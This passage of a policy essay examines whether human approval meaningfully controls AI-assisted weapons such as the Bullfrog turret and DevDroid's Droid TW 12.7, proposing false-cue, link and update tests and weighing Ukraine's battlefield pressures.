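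Armies have a reason to prefer software settings to a physical interlock. A gun that defends against drones may need to fire faster than a person can approve, and an interlock that always requires someone to press a trigger would prevent that. A designer could allow automatic fire only above a certain elevation, with a mechanical switch that cuts the automatic-fire circuit when the barrel drops below it. The gun could not then fire automatically at a drone flying low over a field, and it could still fire automatically at a man on a roof. But changing a menu setting alone would not let it fire automatically at infantry on the ground.

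### The Bullfrog turret

The Bullfrog is a turret that the American company Allen Control Systems builds around an M240 machine gun. The US Marine Corps selected it in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). TechSpot reports an initial prototype contract of $6.2 million to integrate it into L-MADIS, an anti-drone system on two light all-terrain vehicles. The vehicles have crews, so this is not an armed ground robot, but it divides the work the way approval robots do. Software detects, identifies and tracks the target and aims the gun, and then an operator approves the shot.

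Critics, including TechSpot, argue that this leaves the person a single decision, perhaps made under pressure and based largely on what the software reports. TechSpot adds that the company's own footage shows the turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) questions whether a person's authorisation is a sufficient safeguard when AI recommends targets more generally.

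In response, the company told The Register, a technology news site, that Bullfrog can identify and target people, but that "robust software protections" prevent it from engaging them without human oversight. The company also said it designed the turret to comply with the laws of war.

If software protections are what prevent the turret from firing automatically at people, it can probably do every step except firing, and changing a setting may be enough to enable that too. The reply doesn't mention a hardware interlock, though it doesn't rule one out. "Human oversight" is also weaker than "human approval", since a person who could only veto a shot would still be overseeing it.

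The approval arrangement seems reasonable against drones. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the gun's stated effective range of 800 metres in 29 seconds, which leaves time for a short check if the crew sees it early. The operator still has to determine whose drone it is and what lies behind it, because M240 bullets that miss can travel more than three kilometres.

Anti-drone work could make the crew worse at judging people on the ground. A marine who has approved 200 correct drone cues has learned to approve cues quickly, and the habit may carry over when the turret marks a man by the road on the same screen. The false-cue test should therefore include sessions in which the turret marks many drones and then a villager.

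Neither TechSpot's report nor the company's reply gives results for any of the six tests, such as how many wrong cues crews refuse, who can switch the turret from air to ground targets, or whether an update can alter the protections. The link tests matter less while the operator sits close to the gun, but would matter a great deal if the Marines moved the turret to a driverless vehicle. The Marine Corps may well have run some of these tests without publishing the results. Until it publishes them, outsiders have only the manufacturer's claim that the protections are robust.

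### The Droid TW 12.7

DevDroid's assurance that the Droid's guns have no automatic shooting option is clearer than the one for Bullfrog, but the company also says it could enable automatic fire. The mode test would show how easily it could do so. The assurance is fairly solid if engineers would have to write new software and fit new parts. But if they only have to change a value in Droid Box, one update could remove human control from many guns at once.

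The 45-day defence suggests that the crew, the drones and the command post worked well together, but the public accounts don't include the number of wrong cues the operator received or refused. For this robot, testers should run the false-cue test twice, once with the drone crew's reports and once without, because an operator who passes only with the drone overhead should not fire without it.

### Soldiers on the spot also shoot the wrong people

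Supporters of armed robots can object that these tests hold a crew to a standard no infantry platoon has ever met. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately and reasons well about it. The American research organisation CNA (2018) wanted diplomats to focus on outcomes, meaning fewer mistaken attacks, rather than on processes such as human control.

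*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a painful example from August 2009, when Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, his men shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

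Ramos nevertheless opposes letting machines make that decision in close ground combat. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him. But he says software only calculates probabilities from pixels, while a soldier in a ruined street has to infer what a crouching child or a figure in a window is about to do. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

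His story is also a warning to anyone designing a trial, because all of his sources agreed and all were wrong. A robot's operator may likewise hear from the software, a drone crew and the command post that a figure is hostile. These reports seem like three independent checks even if two of them only repeat the first. The trial's false cues should therefore include some that every source appears to confirm.

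The objection is right that remote crews should be compared with soldiers, not perfection. Testers can do this by showing the same staged scenes to infantry using their own sights, a remote crew without detection software and a remote crew with it. Suppose the infantry wrongly fire at 10% of the harmless figures, the crew without software at 3% and the crew with it at 6%. Working remotely has then reduced errors, but the software has doubled the remote crew's error rate. An army that compared only the infantry and the crew with software would wrongly conclude that the software had helped.

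Comparing the remote crew's error rate with the infantry's requires measuring how often the crew approves wrong cues, so the comparison is a reason to run the tests. The crew should do better than the infantry, because it is usually under cover and can wait. But a lower error rate per decision can still mean more deaths. A 6% error rate is better than the soldiers' 10% if robots replace them at ten posts, but if robots add ninety posts where nobody used to shoot, the total number of mistakes will probably rise.

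Some critics would reject the comparison. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. This is an argument against removing the human, but it doesn't support keeping a human who only presses a button. How strongly it applies to a gun that fires unless the operator vetoes the shot depends on how often the operator actually intervenes, which the timed test would show.

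### Strict tests in a country under attack

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), a feature by Lucile Brizard, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the final stage. But Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI. He also thinks a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can, and that this will always conflict to some extent with international law. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, asks for clarity because states don't agree on what "autonomous" means.

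Hoskins explains the pressure to agree with the AI by noting that everyone is happy when an operator agrees and is right, but nothing changes when an operator disagrees and is right. This is often true at the front, because a correct refusal leaves no trace. If an operator refuses to fire on a farmer, the farmer walks home and nobody learns that he was a farmer. A trial with planted cues is one of the few places where an army can see correct refusals, count them and reward the people who make them.

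The necessity argument is still strong. If testing delays an armed robot by three months, infantry will hold those trenches in the meantime, and some of them will die. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes interfaces that let one operator manage several robots, and says that battlefield pressure is making it harder for developers to keep their promise of human control. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* raises the concern that human control may remain in name while the number of targets exceeds what any operator can review.

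Most of these tests are cheap. The false-cue test needs recorded video, tablets and ten operators for an afternoon. The link tests need a firing range and someone to disconnect an antenna. Ukraine could also send a robot to the front under teleoperation while it tests the approval mode, so soldiers get the gun before anyone has to rely on the detector. Ukrainian soldiers would be the first to benefit from the tests, since a crew that approves wrong cues may shoot men on its own side whose uniforms resemble the enemy's.

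Frequent updates are the harder problem, because no army can repeat a full trial 20 times a month. An army could instead repeat the false-cue test only after updates that change the detector or the screen, and the stop test only after updates that change the link or the firing controls. A separate firing circuit would help most, because if updates can't alter it, the army doesn't have to check after each one whether the robot can now fire by itself.
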